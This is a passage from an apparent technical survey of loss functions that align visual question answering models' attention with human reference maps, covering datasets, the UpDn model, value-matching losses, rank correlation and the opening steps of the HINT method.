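# Loss functions for aligning attention with human explanations in visual question answering: rank correlation, false sensitivity rate and IoU

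## Background: what an alignment loss compares

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Many VQA models divide the image into regions and give some more weight than others before answering. An alignment loss is an extra training term that penalises differences between the regions such a model relies on and a reference, usually made by people, that marks the regions relevant to the question. The aim is better visual grounding, meaning that the answer depends on the relevant part of the image and not on patterns learned from the wording of questions. Researchers have defined this penalty in several ways, and two alignment losses can differ on which of two models is closer to the reference.

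Visual question answering took its usual form in *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015). Crowd workers were asked to write questions that would stump an imaginary smart robot but that any person could answer from the picture, which produced 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. Ten other people then answered each question. A model's answer earns a third of a point for each of the ten who gave it, up to one point.

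### Answering without the image

Many of these questions have a predictable answer. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in that dataset "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives 87% accuracy. The answers are predictable partly because the question writers could see the picture, and people seldom ask about a clock tower unless there is one. A model that received only the question reached 48.21% accuracy, about four fifths of the 60.36% reached by the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which also received the image.

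Goyal and colleagues tried to fix the data by adding a second photograph for each question. Workers looked through 24 similar photographs for one in which the same question has a different answer, and the resulting pairs became VQA v2. This only partly helped. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and the question-only model still scored 43.01% after training on the new data. Answer frequencies also stayed similar in the training and test questions, so guessing answers that were common in training still worked on the test.

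VQA-CP (for "changing priors") removes that advantage. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They pooled the existing training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and answer, so that every "What color is the" question with the answer "white" fell into one group. They then assigned each whole group to either training or test. In the first version of the split, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is tennis in training and skiing in the test set. The training and test sets contain the same kind of photograph, and in the second version 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training. On that second version, the question-only model's accuracy fell from 43.01% to 15.95%, and the 2016 challenge winner's fell from 59.71% to 36.33%.

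Hudson and Manning (2019) reasonably object in *GQA* that such a split penalises models, perhaps unjustly, for learning real regularities in their training data, since an educated guess is legitimate when nothing better is available. Moreover, a higher score on VQA-CP shows that a model relies less on the training frequencies, but not that it uses the right region.

Recent models still have this habit. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That figure reflects the benchmarks as much as the models, since questions with guessable answers reward guessing. A fill-in-the-blank test by Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, is more relevant to alignment losses. In one example, the picture shows women playing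 soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, and the model must complete a caption about what the women are playing. Fang and colleagues selected cases in which a model chose a wrong word from the text alone and kept it after receiving the image. When asked directly in those cases, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, still confirmed 92.9% of the time that the correct item was in the picture. A model can therefore detect the evidence without using it for its answer, and alignment losses try to train models to use it.

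### The UpDn model

Most experiments with alignment losses have used one model, UpDn ("bottom-up and top-down"). *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model, which won the 2017 VQA challenge. UpDn works in three steps.

The model first uses an object detector, Faster R-CNN, to draw boxes, called regions, around objects and other salient parts of the image. The detector averages the visual features inside each box into a vector of 2,048 numbers, written v_i for region i. It does not receive the question. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) keeps 36 boxes per image. Other models divide the image into a grid of equal patches and use those as regions.

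Next come the attention weights, which depend on the question. A recurrent network turns the question into a vector q. A small trained network reads v_i and q together and gives each region a raw score a_i, and a softmax converts the raw scores into weights:

α_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

The attention weights α_i are therefore never negative and always sum to one. The model uses them to take a weighted average of the region vectors, v̂ = Σ_i α_i v_i. Only this average is passed on, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the rest of the model.

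In the last step, the model transforms v̂ and q, multiplies them element by element, and passes the product through further layers that give every candidate answer a score between 0 and 1. The answer with the highest score is the model's output. Because q is used again here, the final layers can favour "hot dog" because of the question, whatever v̂ contains. This is one reason why attention weights may not show what drives an answer. UpDn is open to this problem. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that its accuracy is 62.85% on VQA v2 and 39.49% on VQA-CP.

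Hence the interest in a second quantity, sensitivity. The sensitivity of answer a to region i is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over the features:

S(a, i) = Σ_d ∂score(a) / ∂v_i,d

where d runs over the 2,048 features. It measures how much the score of that answer would change if all the features of that region rose slightly. Sensitivities can be negative, they have no fixed scale, and they do not sum to one. There is also a separate set for every answer. For one image and question UpDn has a single list of 36 attention weights, but it has 36 sensitivities for "banana", another 36 for "hot dog", and so on through the candidates.

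Selvaraju et al. and Wu and Mooney both adapted this measure from Grad-CAM, an older technique for showing which parts of an image a network's output depends on. Wu and Mooney explain two of the changes. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, but they keep them because a negative gradient is evidence against the answer. Grad-CAM also multiplies gradients by the features, but they skip this step so that the measure covers attributes an object does not currently have but might have in a test image. However, large positive and negative gradients within one region can cancel in the plain sum, making an influential region look irrelevant.

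The choice between the two quantities also determines which parts of the network an alignment loss can change. Attention weights depend only on the layers up to the pooling step, so a loss on them has no direct effect on the layers that turn v̂ into an answer. Sensitivity also depends on the layers after pooling, but it is already a gradient, so training on it requires computing the gradient of a gradient.

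### Where reference attention comes from

An alignment loss compares the model's attention with a reference attention, which is a map or a set of scores indicating which regions matter for a question. Reference attention commonly comes from four sources, which do not all measure the same thing.

VQA-HAT is the most direct source of human attention maps. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave crowd workers a blurred photograph and a question, and let them sharpen parts of the photograph with the mouse until they could answer. The attention map records which parts they sharpened. In the first version, workers did not know the answer and often stopped too soon. Someone counting players might sharpen a group of two, answer "2" and never uncover the third. Das and colleagues settled on a version that showed workers the answer and asked them to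 sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group answered from these partly sharpened photographs with 78.7% accuracy, against 80.0% for people who saw the originals. The maps therefore include nearly everything a person needs to answer, though they record a deliberate selection rather than where people would look unprompted. Das and colleagues collected maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions.

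For VQA-X, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, asked people to justify in words the answers in 32,886 question-answer pairs. They favoured questions previously rated as needing a person aged at least nine, because simpler ones, such as the colour of a banana, leave little to explain. People also outlined the visual evidence, but only for validation and test images, so training on VQA-X requires converting the words into image regions. Wu and Mooney extract the nouns from each explanation and select the detected objects whose category names are close to those nouns in a standard word-vector space. For example, "There is a fork near the cake" would yield the fork and the cake. They keep six objects per question, so the reference is a set of candidates rather than a graded map. They also tried the same procedure using only the nouns in the question and answer,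 which requires no human explanations.

GQA instead starts from the regions and generates questions about them. Hudson and Manning used Visual Genome, a collection of images with boxes around the objects and labels for their attributes and relations. A program generated 22 million questions from these labels, such as "What color is the apple on the white table?" Because the program built each question from labelled objects, the dataset can link the words of the question and the answer to boxes in the image. This provides references at a very large scale without extra annotation, but the questions are synthetic.

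Automatic procedures label the relevant region without people marking it. For medical images, *QCAP-VQA* (Zhao, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to propose regions of a scan, ranks them mainly by how well they match the text of the question, and projects up to three of the best onto a grid of 14 × 14 patches. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) segments the image, repaints segments with an image generator, and selects those whose repainting makes a judge model less confident of the correct answer. Two judge models must agree on a region, which left 2,019 usable labels from 5,000 questions. The labels mark what models depend on, and Jojic and colleagues state that they are not meant to reproduce human judgement. If both judge models rely on the same irrelevant region, that region would presumably end up in the label.

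### From a pixel map to region scores

A VQA-HAT map gives a value to every pixel, whereas UpDn has 36 overlapping boxes. Selvaraju and colleagues bridge the gap with a formula that later work took over. For a given box, let E_in be the average value of the human map inside the box and E_out the average value outside it. The score of the region is

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

If a person marks 20 pixels of a 100-pixel image with the value 1 and leaves the rest at 0, a box of 40 pixels that covers half of the marked area has E_in = 10/40 = 0.25, E_out = 10/60 ≈ 0.17 and s = 0.6. When the marked pixels are as dense inside the box as outside, s is 0.5, and a box that contains none of them scores 0. Multiplying the whole map by a constant does not change s, and because both terms are averages, a box does not score higher merely by being large.

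A large box does not always score lower. A box that fits the marked area exactly has E_out = 0 and scores 1, and so does an 80-pixel box that contains the whole marked area plus 60 irrelevant pixels, because nothing marked remains outside it. The scores also do not sum to one across regions, so a loss that compares them with attention weights as a distribution must first divide each score by the sum of all the scores.

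Box annotations need a different rule. For GQA, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) scores each detected region by its highest intersection over union (IoU) with any relevant object. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Both rules use only location, so they can give high scores to regions containing the wrong objects.

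### The training objective

With a reference and a model quantity in hand, nearly every method trains on an objective of the same shape:

L = L_task + λ · L_align

L_task is the ordinary loss for answering. For UpDn, it is a binary cross-entropy between the model's answer scores and the scores derived from the ten human answers. L_align is the alignment loss, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0, the reference has no influence. If λ is very large, the model can lower the total loss by reproducing the reference while its answers get worse.

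Researchers set λ by trial. Jojic and colleagues start with a value that makes the alignment term about a quarter the size of the task loss, then tune it for each source of labels. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the task loss by 10 instead, which, apart from overall scale, is the same as giving the alignment loss a weight of 0.1. Wu and Mooney use two alignment terms, each with its own weight. The same form of loss is also used with current vision-language models, which generate their answers word by word. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) adds a weighted attention loss to the usual next-token prediction loss and uses a program to construct the reference maps.

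The reference is used only during training. At test time the model receives only an image and a question. Not every training question needs a reference. In the objective of Zhao and colleagues, a question without a valid reference contributes no alignment loss, and Selvaraju and colleagues used human maps for only about 6% of the VQA data.

The formula does not specify which model quantity L_align takes (attention weights or sensitivities) or how it compares that quantity with the reference. A comparison can also be left out of the objective and used only as a score after training. Rank correlation, false sensitivity rate and intersection over union entered this literature mainly as scores, and a model that does well on a score was not necessarily trained on it.

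### Four regions and three maps

A small example shows how the comparisons differ. Wu and Mooney describe a photograph of a man with a banana and the question "What is the man eating?" Their UpDn baseline answered "hot dog", which is a far more common answer in the training data. Suppose the image has only four regions of equal size (the banana, the man's hand, a plate and a window) and the reference attention, rescaled to sum to one, is 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Three invented models have the following attention weights.

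| | Banana | Hand | Plate | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Map A | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Map B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Map C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Map A ranks the regions in the right order, but its weights are all close to the 0.25 that uniform attention would give each region, and a fifth of the pooled vector comes from the window. Map B gives the most weight to the main region, slightly more than the reference does, but it misorders the rest, with the window above the plate and the plate above the hand. Map C reverses the reference order, so the window gets the most weight and the banana the least.

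Any sensible comparison should rank C last, but the order of A and B depends on what the reference is meant to show. B is much better if the reference is meant to show that the banana should dominate the answer. If it is meant to show how a model should rank all the evidence, down to the hand mattering more than the window, A is exactly right and B has three of its six pairs of regions in the wrong order.

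## Matching the reference map value by value

The most direct alignment losses compare the model's attention map with the reference map one region at a time. Let p_i be the reference attention for region i, rescaled to sum to one, and α_i the model's attention weight. Mean squared error, cross-entropy, KL divergence and cosine similarity are all optimal when α_i = p_i for every region. They score the imperfect maps that occur during training differently, and their results differ for maps A and B.

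### What each loss punishes

Mean squared error averages the squared differences over the N regions:

L_MSE = (1/N) Σ_i (α_i − p_i)²

Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so one region that is off by 0.3 adds as much to the loss as nine regions that are each off by 0.1. Errors of the same size count equally whether the map gives a region too much weight or too little. In map A, the banana has 0.30 less weight than in the reference, which accounts for about 60% of the loss. Map B's largest error is 0.25, on the hand, and its total loss is lower than A's.

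Cross-entropy and KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence use logarithms instead:

L_CE = −Σ_i p_i log α_i

L_KL = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / α_i)

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by the entropy of the reference, which training cannot change, so their gradients are identical. In both, the penalty for a region with a nonzero reference value grows without limit as the region's predicted weight approaches zero. The hand has a weight of 0.05 in map B and 0.30 in the reference, which adds 0.3 × ln 6 ≈ 0.54 to the KL divergence. This is more than B's total because the banana's excess weight contributes a negative term. Regions with a reference value of zero contribute nothing directly, so the 0.20 that map A gives the window increases its loss only by leaving less weight for other regions.

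Cosine similarity divides the sum of products by the lengths of the two maps, and the loss is one minus the result:

cos(α, p) = Σ_i α_i p_i / (‖α‖ ‖p‖)

Multiplying either map by a positive constant doesn't change their cosine similarity, so the measure also works for quantities without a fixed scale, such as sensitivities. The regions with the largest values dominate the measure, which favours map B. Researchers have also tried cosine alignment on GQA.

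| | Mean squared error (lower is better) | KL from the reference (lower is better) | Cosine similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.037 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Map B | 0.024 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Map C | 0.115 | 1.09 | 0.40 |

All three put C last. Squared error and cosine prefer B, whereas KL prefers A, which leaves no relevant region nearly empty.

The choice of loss also affects how easily training can correct a mistake. The gradient of KL with respect to a region's raw score a_i is α_i − p_i. The softmax gives the gradient of squared error an additional factor of α_i. For the hand in map B, the gradient has size 0.25 under KL and about 0.03 under squared error, and averaging the squared error over the regions would make the latter smaller still. If the hand's weight fell almost to zero, the KL gradient would rise towards 0.30 and the squared-error gradient would vanish. Squared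 error is therefore poor at restoring weight to a region that the model has almost stopped attending to.

KL also depends on which map comes first, so the term "KL loss" is incomplete unless the direction is given. *Learning to Look* (2025), which trains an image classifier rather than a VQA model, uses the opposite direction, Σ_i α_i log(α_i / p_i). This version penalizes weight on regions that the reference leaves empty, and it is infinite if the model gives any weight to a region where the reference is zero. Moving 0.01 of the reference from the banana to the window avoids the infinity. The reversed divergence is then 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B, so B has the lower loss, whereas A has the lower loss in the original direction.

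### Human-like maps for every question

People have marked maps for only a fraction of the VQA questions, so Qiao, Dong and Xu (2017), in *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering*, trained a network to imitate the human maps and produce them for the rest. Their Human Attention Network (HAN) produces several attention maps over a 14 × 14 grid and merges them with a small recurrent network. They trained it with squared error on VQA-HAT. On held-out questions, its rank correlation with human maps was 0.668, against 0.623 between different people. A network trained on many annotators presumably learns what their maps have in common, which would agree with each person better than another individual's map does. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that HAN is better than people at finding the evidence.

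Qiao and colleagues then used HAN to generate a map for every question in VQA v2. They called these maps the Human-Like Attention (HLAT) dataset and used them to train an existing VQA model, again with squared error. Accuracy rose from 61.84% to 61.99% when the model used two attention maps per question, and from 61.55% to 61.66% when it used one. Accuracy on counting questions rose by about 0.4 points in both cases, while yes/no accuracy fell slightly with one map.

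A gain of 0.15 points is very small for a reference that agrees so well with people. One possible reason is that the loss affects the model's original attention maps only indirectly. In the equations of Qiao and colleagues, those maps pool the image features. An extra recurrent network also combines them into a merged map, and the loss compares this merged map with the reference. The extra network can learn to turn poor maps into a good one, which would lower the alignment loss while barely changing what the answer layers receive.

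### Mining references from existing annotations

*Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (Zhang, Niebles and Soto, 2018) takes its references from Visual Genome's object boxes and short descriptions of boxed regions, instead of from human attention maps. For each question, its method, attention supervision mining (ASM), automatically selects the description that shares the most nouns and verbs with the question and answer, requiring at least two matches. It also selects objects whose names match the nouns. This produced usable references for about 700,000 of one million question-answer pairs. The model has two attention maps, one trained on the object boxes and the other on the larger described regions.

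The loss is the KL divergence from the reference map, multiplied by a weight that falls along a cosine curve from 1 at the start of training to 0 at the end. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the reference maps are partly subjective, so the model should gradually become free to depart from them. They tested the falling weight on MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, by also training a version with the weight fixed at 1.

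| MCB on VQA v2 | Accuracy | Rank correlation with VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment loss | 62.27% | 0.276 |
| KL, decaying weight | 62.24% | 0.517 |
| KL, fixed weight | 60.51% | 0.580 |

The fixed weight produced the most human-like attention and the worst answers. Zhang and colleagues observed that the attention loss dominated late in training. This is plausible, since the answer loss keeps shrinking as the model fits its training data, while a noisy reference leaves an error that the model cannot remove. Even with the decaying weight, accuracy did not change, although rank correlation, which these experiments used only for evaluation, nearly doubled. Two stronger models, MFB and MFH, each gained 0.14 points.

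### Matching distributions with a discriminator

A model can also supply its own reference. Patro, Anupriy and Namboodiri (2020), in *Explanation vs Attention*, computed a Grad-CAM map for the correct answer to each training question and trained the attention to resemble it. The correct answer is available only in training, so the Grad-CAM map contains information that the attention layers lack. Patro and colleagues argued that the two kinds of map have different distributions and that squared error is therefore too rigid. They compared it with three alternatives:

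- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average features of a set of attention maps with those of a set of reference maps.
- CORAL compares the covariances of the features, meaning how they vary together.
- An adversarial loss trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell reference maps from attention maps, while the attention layers learn to fool it. One version of the discriminator judges each location separately.

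MMD and CORAL are looser than the losses above because they are usually computed over a batch, and shuffling the references among the questions in that batch would not change the result. The loss can therefore be low when the attention maps resemble the references as a group but are wrong for the individual questions.

In *Self Supervision for Attention Networks*, Patro, Kasturi and colleagues later repeated the comparison with another automatic reference. They gave a trained model 500 randomly masked versions of each image, found the one that made it most confident in the correct answer, and used the model's attention on that version as the reference. Both papers used VQA v1 and measured rank correlation against VQA-HAT without training on it.

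| Loss | Accuracy, Grad-CAM reference | Rank correlation | Accuracy, masked-image reference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 0.243 | 58.08% | 0.08 |
| CORAL | 59.4% | 0.256 | 59.23% | 0.10 |
| MMD | 58.9% | 0.257 | 61.02% | 0.13 |
| Squared error | 60.8% | 0.268 | 60.42% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 62.3% | 0.290 | 61.76% | 0.15 |
| Adversarial, by location | 63.6% | 0.307 | not tested | not tested |

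The adversarial loss ranked first both times. MMD and squared error swapped ranks, so their order seems to depend on the reference or the model. The gains in the first paper are probably overstated, because its baseline reaches 56.7%, while the same paper lists the published version of that model, the stacked attention network, at 58.7%.

Adversarial training caused problems such as oscillation and vanishing gradients, which Patro and colleagues countered by adding divergence terms. They report that KL divergence failed completely in this setting when the two distributions barely overlapped, while Jensen–Shannon divergence worked well. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each map with the average of the two.

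### One map for several reasoning steps

All these methods assume that a single map can represent the evidence for a question. That is doubtful for "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", where a person might look for the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. A single map must divide its weight among all three, so a model that matches it perfectly will never focus on just one of them.

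*AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a loss for each reasoning step. It converts the small program that GQA provides for each question into a sequence of operations such as "select", "filter" and "relate", each with its own relevant boxes. Each detected region's reference value is the sum of its IoUs with those boxes, divided by the total over all regions. The method, AiR-M, predicts an operation and an attention map at each step. Its objective combines the answer loss, a KL loss for each map and a cross-entropy loss for each operation. The weight on the attention loss decays as in ASM.

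Chen and colleagues compared AiR-M with the earlier methods on GQA. PAAN is the location-by-location adversarial method. The table gives percentage accuracy on GQA's two test sets, test-dev and test-standard.

| Model and test set | No alignment loss | PAAN | HAN | ASM | AiR-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, test-dev | 51.31 | 48.03 | 49.96 | 52.96 | 53.46 |
| UpDn, test-standard | 52.31 | 48.92 | 50.58 | 53.57 | 54.10 |
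| MUTAN, test-dev | 50.78 | 46.40 | 48.76 | 51.46 | 51.81 |
| MUTAN, test-standard | 51.16 | 47.22 | 48.99 | 52.36 | 52.42 |
| BAN, test-dev | 50.14 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 53.36 |
| BAN, test-standard | 50.38 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 54.15 |

The adversarial method, which had performed best in both of its earlier comparisons, performed worst here, below even the model with no alignment loss. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the losses, because HAN and PAAN were designed for grids, while UpDn uses object boxes. The methods also learn from different references, so the table cannot show whether squared error, the human-like maps or the move to boxes caused HAN's decline.

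The evidence for separate steps is weaker than the table suggests. With one combined map, AiR-M reached 52.84% on UpDn, only 0.62 points less than with separate maps. Removing the loss on operations cut accuracy to 50.33%, and removing the attention loss instead cut it to 50.01%. Both are below the 51.31% of the model with no alignment loss, so the stepwise KL loss did not help by itself. In UpDn and MUTAN, AiR-M also averages its step maps before pooling the image features, so the answer layers still receive one weighted average.

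In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) also measured where the supervised models attended. Their score is the average value of the standardised attention map inside the relevant boxes. On UpDn, AiR-M raised this score for seven of eight operations. ASM lowered it for all eight, although it improved accuracy by more than a point. This is probably because ASM's single map spreads over several objects, while the score is higher for concentrated attention.

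They then added a loss for regions the model should avoid. If m_i marks distracting regions, the extra term is Σ_i m_i log α_i, which is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. A program finds the distractors by taking the three regions mentioned most often in other questions about the same image and discarding those that overlap the relevant ones too much. Adding this term to ordinary attention supervision raised UpDn's accuracy from 52.96% to 53.74% on test-dev and from 53.57% to 53.85% on test-standard. Unlike KL from the reference, the term directly penalizes attention to specific wrong regions. It also has no minimum, since it falls without bound as attention to those regions approaches zero, so its coefficient in the objective must be chosen carefully.

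### Large vision-language models

Later work uses the same losses in models that generate answers as text. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* applies KL from the reference at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The loss uses the attention from the last answer token to the image patches, averaged over the heads. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, adding this loss raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 62.64% to 70.23% at counting line intersections, and from 26.28% to 35.77% at pointing to objects in photographs. On RefCOCO, an established test of locating a described object, the gain was at most 0.8 points.

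The largest gains thus came from tasks that mostly require finding the right place in the image. The method also rescales the attention on image patches to sum to one before comparing it with the reference. The loss can therefore move attention between patches, but it does not directly increase the image's share of attention relative to the text, even though neglect of the image was part of the motivation.

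Human data still help in at least one current setting, answering questions about charts. For *ChartGaze*, Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025) recorded 4,638 gaze maps from 32 students answering yes/no questions about charts. The researchers then trained four models with a weighted squared error, which multiplies each squared difference by 1 / (1.1 − p_i), where p_i is the human gaze value at location i. If the map is scaled to peak at 1, errors at the peak count eleven times as much as errors where nobody looked. This partly corrects a weakness of plain squared error, which weights errors equally wherever they occur. Compared with fine-tuning on the answers alone, accuracy rose by 1.19, 1.54 and 2.56 points in three models. The fourth, which had already been trained on over 120,000 charts, improved by 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant.

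*Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) illustrates the advantage of matching a whole map by comparing KL with a loss that only penalises attention outside the hands and face. The simpler loss let attention collapse onto a few patches, and translation quality on the BLEURT scale fell slightly, from 36.82 to 36.47. With KL, which also specifies how to distribute weight among the relevant patches, quality rose to 42.21.

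A detailed target is useful only if it is correct, and whether the loss helps at all can depend on the source of the labels. Jojic and colleagues used squared error against a binary target region and tried labels from several sources. Only two of those sources led to higher accuracy than training on the answers alone.

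## Rank correlation and the pairwise ranking loss

The losses above compare exact values, but the values in a human attention map are partly arbitrary. In VQA-HAT, each mouse stroke over a spot sharpens it further, so its value depends on how thoroughly someone scrubbed it as well as on how relevant it is. The order of the regions may be more reliable, because two people could give the banana quite different values and still agree that it matters more than the plate.

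Rank-based comparisons use only this order. VQA researchers have mostly used rank correlation to score models after training. The best-known method that trains on ranks is HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), by Selvaraju and colleagues. Its loss compares regions two at a time and differs from the rank correlation used for scoring.

### Spearman's coefficient

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value by its rank, with 1 for the highest. Let d_i be the difference between region i's rank in the model's map and its rank in the reference. For N regions without ties, the coefficient is

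ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / (N(N² − 1))

It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, and it averages 0 for unrelated orders. In the banana example, the ranks are:

| | Banana | Hand | Plate | Window | Σ d² | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Map A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Map B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Map C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 | −1.0 |

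Map A gets a perfect score even though its weights are nearly equal. Map B scores only 0.2, although it puts 70% of its weight on the banana and did better than A on both squared error and cosine similarity.

The coefficient also gives equal weight to mistakes at the top and bottom of the list. Map B swaps the hand and the window, which are two places apart, and scores 0.2. A map that swapped the banana and the plate, also two places apart, would get the same score, even though it would rank the plate first. This matters more in real images, where the evidence may cover only a few of the 36 regions. Most of the ranks then belong to background regions, and their order has a large effect on the score.

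### Scoring attention against VQA-HAT

Das and colleagues used rank correlation to test whether VQA models attend to the same places as people. They shrank the model's map and the human map to a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the 196 cells of each, and averaged the correlation over the 1,374 validation questions with human maps. They chose ranks because the softmax temperature can make an attention map sharper or flatter without changing the order of its cells.

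To measure how well people agree, they collected three human maps for each of these questions. They also tested two maps that ignore the question: an artificial blob in the centre of the image, and a saliency map from a model that predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. The VQA models were the stacked attention network (SAN) and a hierarchical co-attention network (HieCoAtt), which produces separate maps for the words, phrases and whole question.

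| Compared with human maps | All human maps | Only maps that avoid the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |
| Saliency map | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Central blob | 0.458 | not reported |
| HieCoAtt, question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Random map | 0.000 | not reported |

The blob uses neither the picture nor the question, yet its score is almost three quarters of the agreement between people. Das and colleagues suggest that people tend to ask about prominent objects, which are often in the middle of a photograph. A model's rank correlation can therefore rise just because its attention has moved towards the centre.

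Not all of the value-matching results beat this baseline. The model of Zhang and colleagues reached 0.517 with a KL loss with a decaying weight, only slightly above the blob. The best adversarial result of Patro and colleagues, 0.307, is well below it. The network that Qiao and colleagues trained to imitate human maps reached 0.668, so it must have learned much more than a preference for the centre.

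For the last column of the table, Das and colleagues removed every human map that correlated positively with the blob. The VQA models' scores fell to between 0.04 and 0.11, so much of their agreement with people may have come from a shared focus on the centre of the image. However, the remaining human maps all avoid the centre, which biases this test against any map that favours it. The small positive scores are therefore some evidence that the models' attention followed the question.

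Ties cause another problem, because people leave many cells untouched and these all have the same value. Das and colleagues broke the ties by adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁴ to the human maps and averaged the results over three runs. This puts the untouched cells in a random order that no model can predict. If a fraction t of the cells is tied, a model that gets everything else right scores about 1 − t³ on average. That is 0.875 when half the cells are untouched and 0.49 when 80% are. Some of the gap between human agreement and a perfect score could come from this procedure.

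For similar reasons, scores from different protocols are not comparable. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses Spearman's coefficient, but compares models with individual people's eye fixations on a 256 × 256 grid. Agreement between people is just 0.272 for one viewing task and 0.248 for the other. A model scoring 0.25 would therefore be about as close to a person as another person is, whereas the same score on VQA-HAT is 40% of human agreement.

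### Why the coefficient is hard to train on

Gradient descent can't directly minimize one minus Spearman's coefficient as an alignment loss, because small changes to a map usually leave every rank unchanged. If training moves 0.09 of map C's weight from the window to the banana, the banana's weight almost doubles, from 0.10 to 0.19, but the order is still fully reversed and the coefficient is still −1. When two regions change places, the coefficient jumps. The derivatives of ranks are therefore either zero or undefined, as Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*.

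One remedy is to replace the ranks with smooth approximations, called soft ranks. The exact rank of region i is one plus the number of regions with a higher value:

rank(i) = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} H(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is the region's value and H is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Engilberge, Chevallier and colleagues (2019), in *SoDeep*, describe a simple version that replaces each step with a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x_j − x_i))). The sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the constant k sets how steeply. For map B, the results are:

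| Ranks of map B | Banana | Hand | Plate | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Soft, k = 100 | 1.00 | 3.99 | 3.00 | 2.01 |
| Soft, k = 10 | 1.01 | 3.35 | 3.00 | 2.64 |

The loss is then the sum of squared differences between the soft ranks and the reference ranks. With k = 10, it is 2.3 for map A, 3.7 for map B and 14.7 for map C. Map A's loss is above zero even though its order is correct, because its weights are too close together for the sigmoids to separate them fully. Training would continue to pull the weights apart.

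A larger k makes the ranks more accurate but the gradients less useful. For two values that differ by 0.1, the slope of the sigmoid is about 2 when k = 10 and only 0.005 when k = 100. A steep sigmoid is almost as flat as the step function it replaces, except near a tie. The small slope is especially unhelpful for badly misplaced regions, whose values may be far from those of their correct neighbours. *Optimization of Rank Losses for Image Retrieval* (2023) avoids this problem with a different smooth function that supplies a gradient until the order is correct.

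Soft ranks have had mixed results in other tasks. Engilberge and colleagues trained a model to predict how memorable short videos are and scored it by Spearman's coefficient, multiplied by 100. The sigmoid version scored 45.7, against 46.2 for an ordinary absolute-error loss and 49.4 for a small recurrent network trained to imitate sorting. Blondel and colleagues computed soft ranks by a faster method, which finds the closest point in a geometric shape whose corners are all the possible rankings. On 21 datasets for ranking labels, adding their soft ranks improved results on 15, made little difference on 4 and worsened them on 2.

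Computer vision researchers still use soft-rank losses. *RaCo* (2026), for example, trains a detector of distinctive image points with a soft Spearman loss, so that the same point gets a similar rank in two views of a scene. No published VQA work appears to train attention weights or sensitivities on soft ranks. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since UpDn has only 36 regions, or 630 pairs to compare.

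### HINT step by step

HINT starts from a UpDn model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, and fine-tunes it on questions with human attention maps.

1. For each detected region, HINT computes a human importance score from the VQA-HAT map, using the formula s = E_in / (E_in + E_out).
2. It then computes the sensitivity of the correct answer to each region, S_i = S(correct, i).
3. It goes through all pairs of regions and selects those that the sensitivities order differently from the human scores.
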